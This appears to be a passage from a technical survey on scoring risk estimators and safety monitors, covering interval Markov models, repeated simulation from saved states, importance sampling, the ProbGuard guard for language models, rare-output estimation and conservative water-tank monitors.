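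When a model leaves choices open, the highest risk over all schedulers is an upper limit, and the real system's risk may be well below it. If the limit for a landing is 0.2 and a trained estimator outputs 0.05, the comparison shows only that the estimator is less cautious than the worst case. The estimate could still be right, because the drivers may usually wait. An estimate above 0.2 would definitely be wrong under the model. To measure calibration error, engineers need a model that assigns probabilities to every choice.

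### Sampling sequences or checking them all

Engineers still have to choose which sequences to compare. For alarms, *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* covers every sequence up to a fixed length. The monitor is a finite automaton, a machine that changes state with each reading and raises an alarm in some of its states. With a threshold of 0.25 and at most three readings, an automaton that raises an alarm after two icy readings in a row is correct for the driving example. The riskiest sequence for which it raises no alarm is a dry reading followed by an icy one, with a risk of 0.1.

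Finding that riskiest sequence is easy with three readings, but the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. The paper proves that it is intractable in general to decide whether an automaton misclassifies any sequence, or even to approximate the highest risk of any sequence. The paper's tool uses search methods that work on models with thousands of states, but it is not guaranteed to finish quickly on a new model. This procedure does not apply directly to a neural network that outputs a probability, because such a network is not a small automaton. The practical alternative is to sample sequences and compute the reference risk for each, as Skurka and colleagues do.

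### Learning the model as intervals

Skurka and colleagues aimed to build good risk estimators rather than test existing ones. Their experiments are also the most direct evidence available on how the comparison works, because each benchmark is a known hidden Markov model. This let the researchers compute the ideal estimator's exact output and measure how far each learned estimator was from it.

Their method starts from simulation runs in which the full state is visible, although the finished estimator sees only observations. The developer specifies the possible states and transitions, using knowledge such as Newtonian physics, and the learner fills in the probabilities. It stores an interval for each transition probability, starting close to [0, 1]. Suppose a batch of runs visits a state N times and takes a particular transition k times. The new limits are

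lower = (n × old lower + k) / (n + N)

upper = (n × old upper + k) / (n + N)

where n is the weight given to earlier evidence. If n is 10 and the interval is [0.01, 0.99], then 10 transitions in 40 visits narrow it to [0.20, 0.40], while 1 transition in 4 visits leaves it at [0.08, 0.78]. When new frequencies fall outside an interval, the learner uses a smaller n for the limit on that side, which moves that limit further towards the new data.

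The estimator then reports the highest risk that any model within the intervals can produce. In the driving example, suppose the learner knows the transitions from the dry state exactly but knows only that a car on ice stays on ice with a probability between 0.2 and 0.3, leaves the road with a probability between 0.2 and 0.3, and otherwise returns to a dry road. After dry, icy, icy, the highest risk comes from the largest chance of leaving the road and the smallest chance of staying on ice:

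(0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.67

The opposite choice gives 0.51, and the reference risk of 0.59 lies between the two values. Skurka and colleagues prove that the reported maximum is never below the ideal estimate if the true model lies within the intervals. They also prove that the intervals converge to the true probabilities as the number of samples tends to infinity, but this does not establish how likely the intervals are to contain the true values after a limited number of runs.

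Ordinary sampling narrows the intervals quickly for common states and slowly for rare ones. The researchers therefore added a refinement loop:

1. Draw observation sequences from the system.
2. Compute the lowest and highest risk of each sequence over all models within the intervals.
3. Stop if the average difference between the two is below a chosen limit.
4. Otherwise, take the sequences with wide ranges, start new simulations from states that those sequences could have reached, update the intervals and repeat.

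Skurka and colleagues also tried a version that first determines whether a wide range comes from uncertainty about the current state or about what happens next. This version was only marginally better on average. Both versions need a simulator that can start from any chosen state, which a fleet of real vehicles cannot provide.

### Mean distance to the ideal estimator

Skurka and colleagues score each estimator by its mean distance from the ideal one over the sampled sequences:

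distance = (1 / number of sequences) × Σ |ideal estimate − learned estimate|

The mean distance is a stricter measure than the expected calibration error (ECE). If the sequences occur in the sample as often as in operation, the ECE under the model cannot exceed the mean distance, because the calibration gap within any group of similar estimates is the average of the positive and negative errors, which is never larger than the average of their sizes. A small ECE does not guarantee a small mean distance. In the driving example, the estimator that uses only the latest reading has an ECE of zero, but its mean distance from the reference risk is 0.22.

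Like the ECE, the mean distance does not show whether the estimator overstates or understates the risk, and it mostly reflects common sequences. A distance of 0.012 could mean that every estimate is off by about 0.01, or that 2% of them are off by 0.6 and the rest are exact. An engineer worried about rare situations should also record the largest understatement and deliberately include rare sequences in the sample.

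### What the benchmarks showed

The benchmarks included runway landings, pairs of robots in which one observes the other, and the board game snakes and ladders, where the "risk" is the chance of reaching the final square. Skurka and colleagues ran each method 10 times and tested it on 500 sequences, or 200 for the largest models. They compared the interval models with ordinary hidden Markov models that estimate each probability by counting, and with two estimators that learn directly from the data without a model. These two were a regression and a neural network with conformal prediction, which uses extra data to put statistical error bounds on the network's predictions.

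Refinement brought the interval models closer to the ideal estimator, but the improvement varied widely between benchmarks. On a robot benchmark with some state variables withheld, the final distance was 0.047 with refinement and 0.075 without it. The learner with refinement matched the final result of the learner without it after exploring about two thirds as many states. On a runway benchmark with 1,170 states, the distance was 0.012 with refinement and already only 0.014 without it, so there was little room for improvement.

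The interval models and the models with single-valued probabilities differed mainly in the direction of their errors. On a robot benchmark with 1,001 states, the single-valued models understated the risk for almost half of the sequences, while the interval models almost always overstated it. Ordinary estimation error would produce an understatement rate near one half, because probabilities estimated by counting are as likely to be too low as too high. Most of the understatements were small.

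Errors in the risk estimates can be large in rarely visited parts of a model. In one test, researchers built a benchmark with 15 sections, each harder to reach than the one before, and searched for sequences with a positive risk. The single-valued models were trained on very few runs through some of the sections and sometimes gave a low risk to a highly dangerous sequence. The interval models had wide intervals there and overstated the risk instead. Random sampling would almost never have included these sequences, so a comparison based on it would have missed the errors.

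Skurka and colleagues also report missed-alarm and false-alarm rates, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. An unsafe sequence with an estimate of 0.3 raises no alarm at thresholds above 0.3, which make up 70% of the range, so the average missed-alarm rate is 1 minus the mean estimate for unsafe sequences. The average false-alarm rate is the mean estimate for safe sequences. For the robot benchmark with 1,001 states, the single-valued models had averages of 0.761 and 0.171, almost identical to the ideal estimator's 0.761 and 0.170, because their errors on individual sequences cancelled out. The interval models had averages of 0.706 and 0.214, so they overstated the risk by about 0.05 on average. They were safer than the single-valued models on this benchmark, but their estimates were less accurate as probabilities.

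The table gives the averages for three other benchmarks, with the missed-alarm rate first and the false-alarm rate second:

| Benchmark | Ideal | Interval model | Regression | Conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway, 1,170 states | 0.725 / 0.164 | 0.713 / 0.174 | 0.748 / 0.165 | 0.383 / 0.503 |
| Same runway, variables withheld | 0.713 / 0.167 | 0.675 / 0.197 | 0.754 / 0.172 | 0.317 / 0.591 |
| Snakes and ladders, variables withheld | 0.689 / 0.043 | 0.671 / 0.053 | 0.866 / 0.063 | 0.506 / 0.493 |

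The conformal estimator missed few alarms because it assigned high risk to nearly every sequence. On the first runway benchmark, its mean estimate for safe sequences was 0.503, compared with 0.164 for the ideal estimator. The regression underestimated risk in snakes and ladders, where its mean estimate for sequences that should have triggered an alarm was 0.134 instead of 0.311.

These results do not establish that learning without a model is generally worse. Skurka and colleagues attribute the conformal estimator's poor accuracy to its design for deterministic dynamics, where the current state determines everything that follows. The regression was a basic one from a standard software library, and none of the baselines was a recalibrated network like those Mao and colleagues trained on camera images. Part of the model-based learners' advantage also comes from extra information, since they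 received the full states from the simulator and a list of the possible transitions.

### Withheld variables and larger models

The advantage shrank when the researchers withheld some state variables. Withholding a variable merges states that behave differently, so the next step no longer depends only on the observed state. The intervals may then contain no model that matches the real system, and neither the convergence result nor the guarantee against understating the risk applies. In snakes and ladders with variables withheld, the interval models understated the risk of a significant number of sequences, though fewer than the single-valued models did. The averages in the table also don't show this, because the interval models' missed-alarm rate is below the ideal rate overall and above it only at some thresholds.

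On the runway benchmark, withholding variables seems to have made the interval models' estimates more conservative. Their mean estimate for safe sequences was 0.03 above the ideal estimate, compared with 0.01 when they had all the variables. But the researchers also stopped the refinement loop earlier when they withheld variables, at an average range of 0.01 instead of 0.001, so the missing variables may not explain the whole difference.

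All the methods failed on the two largest runway models, which have 10,760 and 21,520 states and sequences of 125 readings. The full version of the larger model did not finish within 12 hours. Every learned estimator was far from the ideal on the smaller model and on the larger model with variables withheld, though the interval models still tended to err on the safe side. Skurka and colleagues suspect that they stopped the refinement too early and that violations were much rarer in these models. Rare violations, which are the main reason for using a reference model, would then also make it hard to learn one from simulation runs.

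The comparison still showed how poor the estimators were on these models, because the researchers had the exact probabilities. One reason to use a learned estimator even when such a model is available is speed. On a robot benchmark with 2,161 states, an estimate took 20 milliseconds with the interval model, 1.8 with the single-valued model and 0.003 with the regression, though the researchers had not optimised the interval model for speed. Engineers can use a slow reference model to check a fast estimator before deployment, when a few seconds per sequence do not matter.

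## Comparing estimates with repeated simulation from the same state

An exact calculation needs the probability of every transition between states, which nobody can write down for a detailed driving simulator or a large language model. But engineers can run such a system as many times as their computing budget allows. To find the risk in one situation, they save the state, restart the system from it N times with fresh random numbers, and use the fraction of runs that fail within the horizon as the reference risk. They can't do this on a real road, where each situation occurs once and has one outcome.

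Suppose a simulated car approaches a junction and the estimator outputs a risk of 0.05. The engineers restart the scene 1,000 times, and 20 runs end in a collision. At a true risk of 0.05 they would expect 50 collisions, with a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 6.9

The observed number is more than four standard deviations below the expected number, so the estimate is too high for this state. The true risk in the simulator is probably between 0.01 and 0.03. A few restarts would not have shown this. For example, if the risk were 0.05, there would be a 36% chance of seeing no collisions in twenty runs.

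As in the runway example, an estimate can be too high for one state and still be the best estimate possible from the camera images. To check the estimator fairly, the engineers have to restart the simulation from many states that fit the same images, in proportion to how likely each state is, and average the results.

This difficulty does not arise with language models if the monitor reads the whole conversation. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probabilities for the next token depend only on the text so far. The text is therefore the complete state, and the monitor receives the same information that is used to restart the simulation.

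Restarts also avoid an error in some faster formulas for robot collisions, because each run is counted once, however many points along the path it contains. These formulas calculate a collision probability at each point and combine the probabilities as if collisions at different points were independent. *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path* (Paiola, Grioli and Bicchi, 2023) explains that the result approaches 1 as the number of points grows. With a 1% chance at each point, the formula gives 10% for 10 points, 63% for 100 and nearly 100% for 1,000.

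The time step still matters, because a simulator that checks for contact only at intervals can miss a brief collision. A car moving at 20 metres per second travels 2 metres between checks made every 0.1 seconds. *Fast Collision Probability Estimation Based on Finite-Dimensional Monte Carlo Method* (Zhang and Quan, 2020) therefore distinguishes the collision probability on the continuous path from the probability at the sampled points. Shortening the time step reduces this error, but adding restarts does not.

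### Simulating the dangerous cases more often

The number of restarts needed grows as the risk falls. A standard error of 10% of the risk takes about 10,000 runs at a risk of 0.01 and 10 million at a risk of 10⁻⁵. *Importance sampling* reduces this number by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they really occur and giving each run a smaller weight to compensate. If P is the real probability of a run's random inputs and Q is their probability in the altered simulation, then

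risk ≈ (1/N) × Σ P/Q

where the sum includes only the runs that fail.

Suppose one landing in 1,000 meets a strong gust, half of those landings fail, and no others do. The risk is 0.0005, so 1,000 ordinary runs will usually contain no failures. If the engineers instead put a gust into half of the runs, each run with a gust has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. About 250 runs then fail, which gives an estimate of 250 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0005. Its standard error is about 5% of the risk, compared with 141% for ordinary simulation.

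Schmerling (2016), in *Evaluating Trajectory Collision Probability through Adaptive Importance Sampling for Safe Motion Planning*, applied the method to a simulated aeroplane with a collision risk of about 0.4%. The simulation mixed ordinary runs with runs whose random disturbances were pushed towards nine likely collisions, such as a wing strike at a particular moment. With 1,000 runs, the standard error was 0.043 percentage points, compared with 0.209 for ordinary simulation, which would need about 24 times as many runs to be as precise. Each weighted run took roughly twice as long, so the method needed about a twelfth of the computing time for the same precision.

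Importance sampling is unreliable when the altered simulation makes some failures rarer than they really are. Suppose that one landing in 2,000 has a sensor fault that always causes a failure, which doubles the total risk from 0.0005 to 0.001, and that the altered simulation includes this fault only once in 100,000 runs. A set of 1,000 runs then has a 99% chance of containing no fault. Without one, the estimate will be about 0.0005, half the true risk, and its small standard error will make it look precise. In the other 1% of sets, a single failure with a weight of 50 pushes the estimate above 0.05. The average over many sets is correct, but if the altered simulation leaves out the fault entirely, even the average is too low.

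Including ordinary runs in the mixture limits this damage. If they make up half the runs, no weight can exceed 2. But when the risk is 0.4%, one collision with a weight of 2 still adds 0.2 percentage points to an estimate from 1,000 runs. In one of Schmerling's examples, a fixed mixture produced two collisions with very high weights. A version that adjusted the mixture as results came in had a slightly smaller standard error on average.

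### A collision estimator scored on single outcomes

In *Collision Probability Distribution Estimation via Temporal Difference Learning*, Steinecker, Luettel and Maehlisch (2024) trained a neural network called CollisionPro on 2,000 episodes from the driving simulator CARLA, 744 of which ended in a collision. The network uses three successive bird's-eye images to estimate the probability of a collision within 0.1 seconds, 0.2 seconds and so on up to 2 seconds.

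The network learns the 0.1-second estimate directly from whether the next step brings a collision. It learns the estimates for longer periods partly from its own estimates at later steps. For example, if the next step is safe, the estimated risk over the following 1.9 seconds can serve as a target for the current two-second estimate. This *temporal-difference learning* resembles the backward calculation for hidden Markov models, but uses recorded steps instead of known transition probabilities.

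Steinecker and colleagues sampled steps near a collision ten times as often as other steps and gave them a tenth of the weight. The network could therefore learn from many collisions without learning an artificially high collision rate, unlike the racing-car predictors that Mao and colleagues trained on balanced data. The simulated traffic was still far more dangerous than real traffic, because other drivers often ran red lights and the test car exceeded the speed limit by 25%.

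The researchers scored the network against the single outcome of each unseen episode. The average signed difference settled near zero, which shows only that overestimates and underestimates balance overall, though the researchers take it as a sign that the learning is unbiased. Across 50 unseen collisions, the two-second estimate exceeded 0.2 in 98% of cases during the last 0.4 seconds before impact, but in only 38% between 1.6 and 2 seconds before impact.

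Steinecker and colleagues offer two explanations for the low early estimates. The network may not have learned the true probabilities, or the images may not contain enough information to predict the collision. They favour the second. Single outcomes cannot settle the question, but restarting the simulation could. Suppose the network estimates a 0.1 probability of collision for a scene 1.8 seconds before a collision. If 10% of restarts from scenes with the same images end in a collision, the estimate was right even though this scene ended in one. If 40% do, the estimate was too low.

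### Partial replies that turn unsafe

Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, used restarts both to train a risk estimator for language models and to score it. Most guard models classify the text they have been given. ProbGuard instead estimates the probability that a partial reply will continue into an unsafe one:

C = P(full reply is unsafe | prompt and reply so far)

The researchers obtained a reference for each partial reply in four steps:

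1. Have a language model write the first few tokens of its reply to a prompt.
2. Save this partial reply and generate 16 separate continuations of up to 512 tokens each.
3. Use a trained judge model, CalibEval, to label each full reply as safe or unsafe.
4. Take the fraction labelled unsafe as the reference risk.

ProbGuard takes as input the prompt and, for each token of the partial reply, the 50 most probable candidates with their probabilities, so it can use likely alternatives as well as the text the language model generated. Huang and colleagues trained it on 3,000 harmful prompts and tested it on 1,000 different prompts from each of three datasets. They compared it with 13 baselines, including guard models, classifiers that read the language model's internal activations, and asking a model directly how confident it is.

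The table gives the scores after ten tokens, along with the lowest baseline score. The Brier score here is the mean squared difference between the estimate and the reference fraction, rather than between the estimate and a single 0-or-1 outcome.

| Language model and prompts | ProbGuard Brier | Lowest baseline Brier | ProbGuard ECE | Lowest baseline ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, PKU | 0.0141 | 0.1151 | 0.0249 | 0.0979 |
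| Qwen3-8B, WildGuard | 0.0215 | 0.1172 | 0.0259 | 0.0999 |
| Qwen3-8B, SEval | 0.0563 | 0.2112 | 0.0539 | 0.1187 |
| Llama3-8B, PKU | 0.0227 | 0.0881 | 0.0275 | 0.1075 |
| Llama3-8B, WildGuard | 0.0328 | 0.0838 | 0.0466 | 0.1238 |
| Llama3-8B, SEval | 0.0690 | 0.1338 | 0.0989 | 0.0942 |
| Gemma2-9B, PKU | 0.0043 | 0.0101 | 0.0070 | 0.0088 |
| Gemma2-9B, WildGuard | 0.0117 | 0.0391 | 0.0130 | 0.0290 |
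| Gemma2-9B, SEval | 0.0272 | 0.0697 | 0.0347 | 0.0600 |

ProbGuard lowered the mean Brier score by 79.6% and the mean ECE by 71.9% compared with the baseline that had the best averages. It had the best Brier score in all nine settings, but a classifier called ShieldHead had a slightly lower ECE on Llama3-8B with SEval prompts. The paper's claim of the best calibration in all nine settings is therefore true only of the Brier score.

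Most of the improvement seems to come from training on restarts, not from the extra token probabilities. On Qwen3-8B with PKU prompts, a version of ProbGuard that read only the chosen tokens had a Brier score of 0.0159, close to the full version's 0.0141, and its ECE of 0.0179 was lower than the full version's. Several of the baselines are also easy to beat, with Brier scores above 0.25, the worst score a constant estimate of 0.5 could get. Their outputs were evidently on the wrong scale, and recalibrating them on some of the restarts would probably have narrowed the gap.

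The reference risks depend on the judge, CalibEval. On annotated replies from PKU, it flagged 94.4% of the unsafe ones and 5.8% of the safe ones. If those rates also hold for the continuations, a partial reply that can never turn unsafe will have an average reference risk of 0.058. More continuations would not reduce this error, and it does not show up in the scores because ProbGuard learned from the same judge.

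Huang and colleagues also used ProbGuard to stop replies after ten tokens. On one set of harmful prompts, this cut the average success rate of six jailbreak attacks (ways to get round a model's safety training) on Qwen3-8B from 54% to 0.8%. This tests ProbGuard as an alarm but doesn't show that its risk estimates are calibrated, because a monitor that stopped every reply would cut the success rate to 0%.

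### Noise in the reference

A fraction based on 16 continuations is itself uncertain, and this adds to the measured error. Let q be the estimate for a partial reply, C the true probability that a continuation receives an unsafe label, and c the fraction of N continuations that do. The difference q − c is the sum of q − C, which is fixed, and C − c, which is random and averages zero. Squaring the sum produces a cross term that also averages zero, so

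average of (q − c)² = (q − C)² + C(1 − C)/N

The second term is largest when C is 0.5. With 16 continuations, its maximum is 0.25/16, or about 0.0156, which is more than ProbGuard's Brier score of 0.0141 on Qwen3-8B with PKU prompts. If every partial reply had an even chance of turning unsafe, a perfect estimator would have scored worse than 0.0141.

The actual noise was smaller, because many partial replies have a risk close to 0 or 1. We can estimate it from Huang and colleagues' comparison of references from 16 and 128 continuations, which used the same model, prompts and reply length. The root mean squared difference was 0.0711. Their results for 8, 32 and 64 continuations suggest that the smaller samples were part of the 128. If so, the mean squared difference should be the average of C(1 − C) multiplied by (1/16 − 1/128). This puts the average of C(1 − C) at about 0.09 and the noise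 in the Brier score at nearly 0.006.

About 40% of the reported mean squared error of 0.0141 is therefore noise in the references. Without it, the mean squared error would be about 0.008, a typical error of 0.09 instead of 0.12. The baselines' scores contain the same noise, so removing it leaves the ranking unchanged and increases ProbGuard's relative lead. On these prompts, the best baseline's mean squared error rises from 8 times ProbGuard's to about 13 times.

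An estimator can also appear to improve as a reply gets longer because the references become less noisy. The outcome usually becomes more certain as the reply goes on, which reduces C(1 − C) and therefore the noise. ProbGuard's Brier score fell from 0.0174 after 5 tokens to 0.0157 after 20. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the additional information, but a fall of 0.03 in the average of C(1 − C) would explain the whole improvement.

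Researchers can remove the noise without knowing C. The quantity c(1 − c) has an average of C(1 − C) × (N − 1)/N, so dividing it by N − 1 gives the noise term on average. The corrected squared error for one partial reply is

(q − c)² − c(1 − c)/(N − 1)

If 4 of 16 continuations are unsafe and the estimate is 0.30, the squared difference minus the estimated sampling variance is 0.0025 − 0.0125 = −0.01. Negative values are normal for individual replies. Researchers should include them when averaging over all replies, because replacing them with zero would make the average too high. The continuations must also be independent of one another and of those used to train the estimator.

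A held-out episode is equivalent to a single restart (N = 1). The noise term is then the full C(1 − C), and the correction is impossible because it would divide by zero. Separating an estimator's error from chance requires at least two restarts from the same state. Because single outcomes carry the full noise term, ProbGuard's Brier scores are not comparable with those of estimators tested on single outcomes. Scored against one continuation per partial reply, ProbGuard's estimates would have a Brier score of about 0.10.

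The ECE is much less sensitive to this noise because it averages the references within each bin. A bin of 100 partial replies contains 1,600 continuations, so the random errors largely cancel.

### Very rare outputs

Sixteen continuations are too few to check low estimates, because a partial reply with a risk of 0.01 has an 85% chance of producing no unsafe continuation among them. Much smaller risks can matter for a widely used model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day, so a failure with a probability of one in a million per message would occur thousands of times a day.

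Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating such probabilities by comparing their estimates with the frequencies in a very large number of ordinary samples. They gave random sequences of tokens to small models with one, two or four layers, and estimated how often a model would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next. They chose tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which they measured with 2³² samples (about 4.3 billion), while each method could run the model only 2¹⁶ times (65,536). Even the large sample was imprecise for the rarest tokens, which would rank first only about four times.

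Two of the methods used importance sampling. One sampled input tokens more often if they tended to raise the target token's score. The other changed one token at a time in a random walk towards high-scoring inputs, so it could find tokens that had an effect only in combination. A third method split the model's final internal activations into two uncorrelated parts, treated the parts as independent and recombined them across samples. This turned n real samples into n² artificial ones without a search for examples.

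Squared error is useless for comparing such small probabilities, since an estimate of zero for a one-in-a-million event has a squared error of only 10⁻¹². Wu and Hilton instead used a loss that depends on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate q:

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Importance sampling had the lowest average loss, with the random walk doing better on larger models. Before scoring the methods, the researchers adjusted each one's estimates with a formula fitted to the known probabilities of other tokens, which someone estimating an unknown risk would not have.

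Importance sampling also requires finding examples of the failure. Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen hash is practically impossible, so importance sampling would give an estimate of zero. But the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

Liu and colleagues studied whole replies to a fixed prompt. Their method generates many partial replies at once and pauses at intervals to copy some and drop others. If 2 of 100 partial replies look as if they may turn toxic, the method replaces those 2 with 50 copies that share their total weight of 0.02, and replaces the other 98 with 50 drawn from among them that share the remaining 0.98. Each of the 100 new partial replies then continues separately. If 10 of the 50 copies made from the first 2 end in a toxic reply and none of the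 others do, the estimate is 10 × 0.02/50 = 0.004. The estimate is correct on average however the method groups the replies, but poor grouping makes it less precise.

For one prompt, a small story-writing model produced a toxic story with a probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, according to 1,048,576 ordinary samples. These are the results of 40 runs of each method, with 14,336 samples per run:

| Method | Mean estimate | Standard deviation between runs |
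|---|---|---|
| Grouping by internal activations, then by toxicity score | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Grouping by toxicity score only | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.79 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Random grouping | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.00 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Twisted SMC (importance sampling) | 1.37 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.31 × 10⁻⁵ |
| LMTailRisk (importance sampling) | 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.72 × 10⁻⁵ |

Ordinary sampling with the same budget would have a standard deviation of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁵. Only the first method in the table improves on that, by roughly as much as doubling the number of samples would. Its standard deviation is still larger than the probability being estimated, so a single run gives little more than the order of magnitude.

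Liu and colleagues also rank the methods by how close their mean estimates are to the reference, but the data are too noisy to support this ranking. The reference is based on about 13 toxic stories and has a standard error of about 28%, while the best method's mean has a standard error of about 25%. That method's reported relative error of 4.2% is therefore partly luck, and is not enough to conclude that it is more accurate than LMTailRisk, whose relative error was 34.7%.

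In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues generated samples for one definition of a toxic story, then lowered the required toxicity score and reused the same samples. The reference probability under this broader definition was 2.89 × 10⁻⁴, based on about 300 toxic stories, and was more precise than the reference in the first experiment. The two importance sampling methods underestimated it by about 60% because they had concentrated on stories that met the original definition. The versions of the new method that used internal activations were within about 2% because they had continued to sample from the original model.

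## Asking only for conservative estimates or bounded error rates

Estimating a very small risk accurately can take many thousands of simulation runs, and an operator may not need an accurate figure. If an alarm makes a plane abandon its landing and try again, overstating the risk wastes fuel and time, which is better than risking lives by understating it. The operator mainly needs assurance that few failures will happen without an alarm, and engineers can often provide it under weaker assumptions than full calibration requires.

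They can keep the probabilities but allow them to err only upwards. For a conservative estimator, the equality in the definition of calibration becomes an inequality, which has to hold for every p that it reports:

P(failure | estimate = p) ≤ p

Alternatively, engineers can ignore whether the risk estimates are accurate probabilities and limit how often the alarm is wrong, for example by guaranteeing that it misses at most 5% of failures.

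A useless monitor can meet either requirement. An estimator that always outputs a risk of 1 is conservative, and a monitor that always raises an alarm never misses a failure. Conservatism is therefore useful only with good discrimination or a low rate of false alarms.

### A pessimistic model and a table of risks

In *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues (2023) build conservative estimates from a deliberately pessimistic model. Before deployment, they divide the system's possible states into small boxes and treat each box as one state of a Markov decision process. The model allows a move from one box to another if any real state in the first box can lead to the second. Since a box covers many real states, the model often leaves open which box comes next, and a model checker computes the risk assuming the worst of these options.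 The results go into a table with one risk for each combination of box and control command.

The test system, a pair of water tanks, shows where the pessimism comes from. Each tank loses 4.3 units of water per step, and the model groups water levels into boxes one unit wide. A level between 45 and 46 falls to between 40.7 and 41.7, which overlaps two boxes. The worst case is always the lower box, so over ten steps with no water coming in, the model allows a fall of 50 units when the real fall is 43. It therefore counts a tank that would still hold 2 units as empty.

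While the system runs, a state estimator gives a probability for each possible state. The monitor uses these probabilities to average the table's risks for the current command, as in the runway example, without doing any model checking.

Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the resulting estimates are conservative under three assumptions:

- For every state and command, the risk in the table is at least as high as the real risk.
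- The state estimator is calibrated, so of the cases in which it gives a state a probability of p, the system is in that state in a fraction p.
- Once the true state is known, the monitor's output carries no further information about whether the system will fail.

Cleaveland and colleagues cannot prove that the table meets the first assumption. The boxes overestimate how far the system can move, but the sensor-error model uses frequencies recorded in simulation, which represent typical rather than worst-case errors. They expect the combination to be conservative on average.

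The proof also has a gap. It takes all the cases with a given monitor output and assumes that each state occurs among them as often as the estimator's probabilities imply. The calibration assumption does not establish this, because it looks at the probability of one state at a time. Suppose three states have risks of 0.1, 0 and 0.4, the table contains exactly these values, and the system meets three situations equally often:

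| States given a probability of 1/2 each | Actual state | Reported risk | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 0.20 | 0 |

Each state receives a probability of 1/2 in two situations and is the actual state in one of them, so the estimator meets the definition of calibration. The other two assumptions also hold. But whenever the monitor reports a risk of 0.25, the actual risk is 0.40.

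The theorem's conclusion holds under the stronger assumption that, among all cases in which the estimator outputs the same complete set of probabilities, each state occurs with its stated frequency. A Bayesian filter with a correct model of the system and its sensors satisfies this assumption. But engineers cannot confirm the assumption by checking the probabilities of individual states.

### The water-tank study and one-sided error

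In the study, each tank holds 100 units and has a noisy level sensor that sometimes reports it as empty or full. A controller can fill one tank at a time. The system fails if a tank runs empty or overflows within 10 steps. Computing the table for 51,005 starting combinations of water levels and commands took about 24 hours on a large server.

Cleaveland and colleagues then ran 500 trials of 50 steps each, and 74 trials ended in failure. To measure conservatism, they introduced a one-sided version of the expected calibration error (ECE), which includes only the errors from bins where the monitor understates the risk. In the earlier example of 200 episodes, the estimator overstated the risk by 0.05 in one half and understated it by 0.10 in the other, so its one-sided error is 0.05. If both errors were reversed, the ECE would stay at 0.075 but the one-sided error would fall to 0.025.

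The researchers compared a monitor that uses the full state distribution with one that uses only the distribution's mean and one that uses the true state. The last column gives the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe moment receives a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen safe one.

| Information used | ECE | One-sided error | Brier score | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the state distribution | 0.0157 | 0.0082 | 0.0292 | 0.828 |
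| Full state distribution | 0.0025 | 0.0009 | 0.0275 | 0.867 |
| True state | 0.0129 | 0.0046 | 0.0273 | 0.870 |

An ECE of 0.0025 is small even for a rare failure. If each failed trial contributed ten unsafe steps, roughly 3% of all steps were unsafe, and the ECE is less than a tenth of that. The Brier scores are less informative, since a constant estimate of 0.03 would have scored about 0.03. The discrimination column is better evidence that the monitor does more than report the average risk.

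On balance, the monitor that uses only the mean slightly understated risk. Understated risk makes up 0.0082 of its ECE, and overstated risk makes up the remaining 0.0075. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of that monitor as conservative in every bin of its reliability diagram. The diagram leaves out bins with fewer than 50 samples, which may contain some of the understatement.

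### Conservative in every situation or on average

The table of risks is meant to overstate the risk in every state, while the monitor built from it only has to overstate the risk on average across all cases that receive the same estimate.

That average can hide large errors. Suppose an estimator outputs 0.12 for a group of landings. Four fifths of them take place in clear weather with a risk of 0.02, and the rest in fog with a risk of 0.30. The average risk is 0.076, so the estimator is conservative on average. But it understates the risk in fog by 0.18, and with an alarm threshold of 0.15 it would never raise an alarm for the landings in fog. The interval models of Skurka and colleagues have a stronger guarantee that holds for each sequence of observations separately, provided that the intervals contain the true model.

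Recorded outcomes can show that estimates are conservative on average at each reported level, but they cannot easily show that the estimates are conservative in every situation. Cleaveland and colleagues point out that checking the table directly would require knowing the real risk of infinitely many states. They rely instead on the low one-sided error of the monitor that knows the true state. This is evidence about averages, and it would be much the same if the table understated the risk in a few rarely visited states.

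### Monitoring the assumptions of a proof

Engineers can sometimes prove that a system is safe as long as certain assumptions hold, such as a limit on sensor noise. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) estimate the probability that such assumptions hold and use it as an estimate of the probability of safety. They verify the system under explicit assumptions, build and calibrate a separate monitor for each assumption, and combine the monitors' outputs into a single confidence estimate.

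The combined confidence is close to calibrated under three conditions:

- The model used in the proof accounts for most of the real system's safe behaviour.
- The system usually fails when the assumptions fail.
- The combined confidence is itself calibrated as a probability that the assumptions hold.

If the errors in meeting these conditions are at most e₁, e₂ and e₃, the ECE of the confidence as an estimate of safety is at most e₁ + e₂ + e₃.

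Guaranteeing a conservative estimate requires much less than guaranteeing a calibrated one. The proof must be valid, and the combined confidence must not overstate the probability that the assumptions hold. Suppose the confidence is 0.9 and the assumptions hold in 90% of such cases. The system is then safe in at least 90% of them, because the proof covers every case in which the assumptions hold. If it also stays safe in 18% of the remaining cases, the probability of safety is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.918. The gap between the confidence and the probability of safety must be small for calibration, but it can be any size for a conservative estimate.

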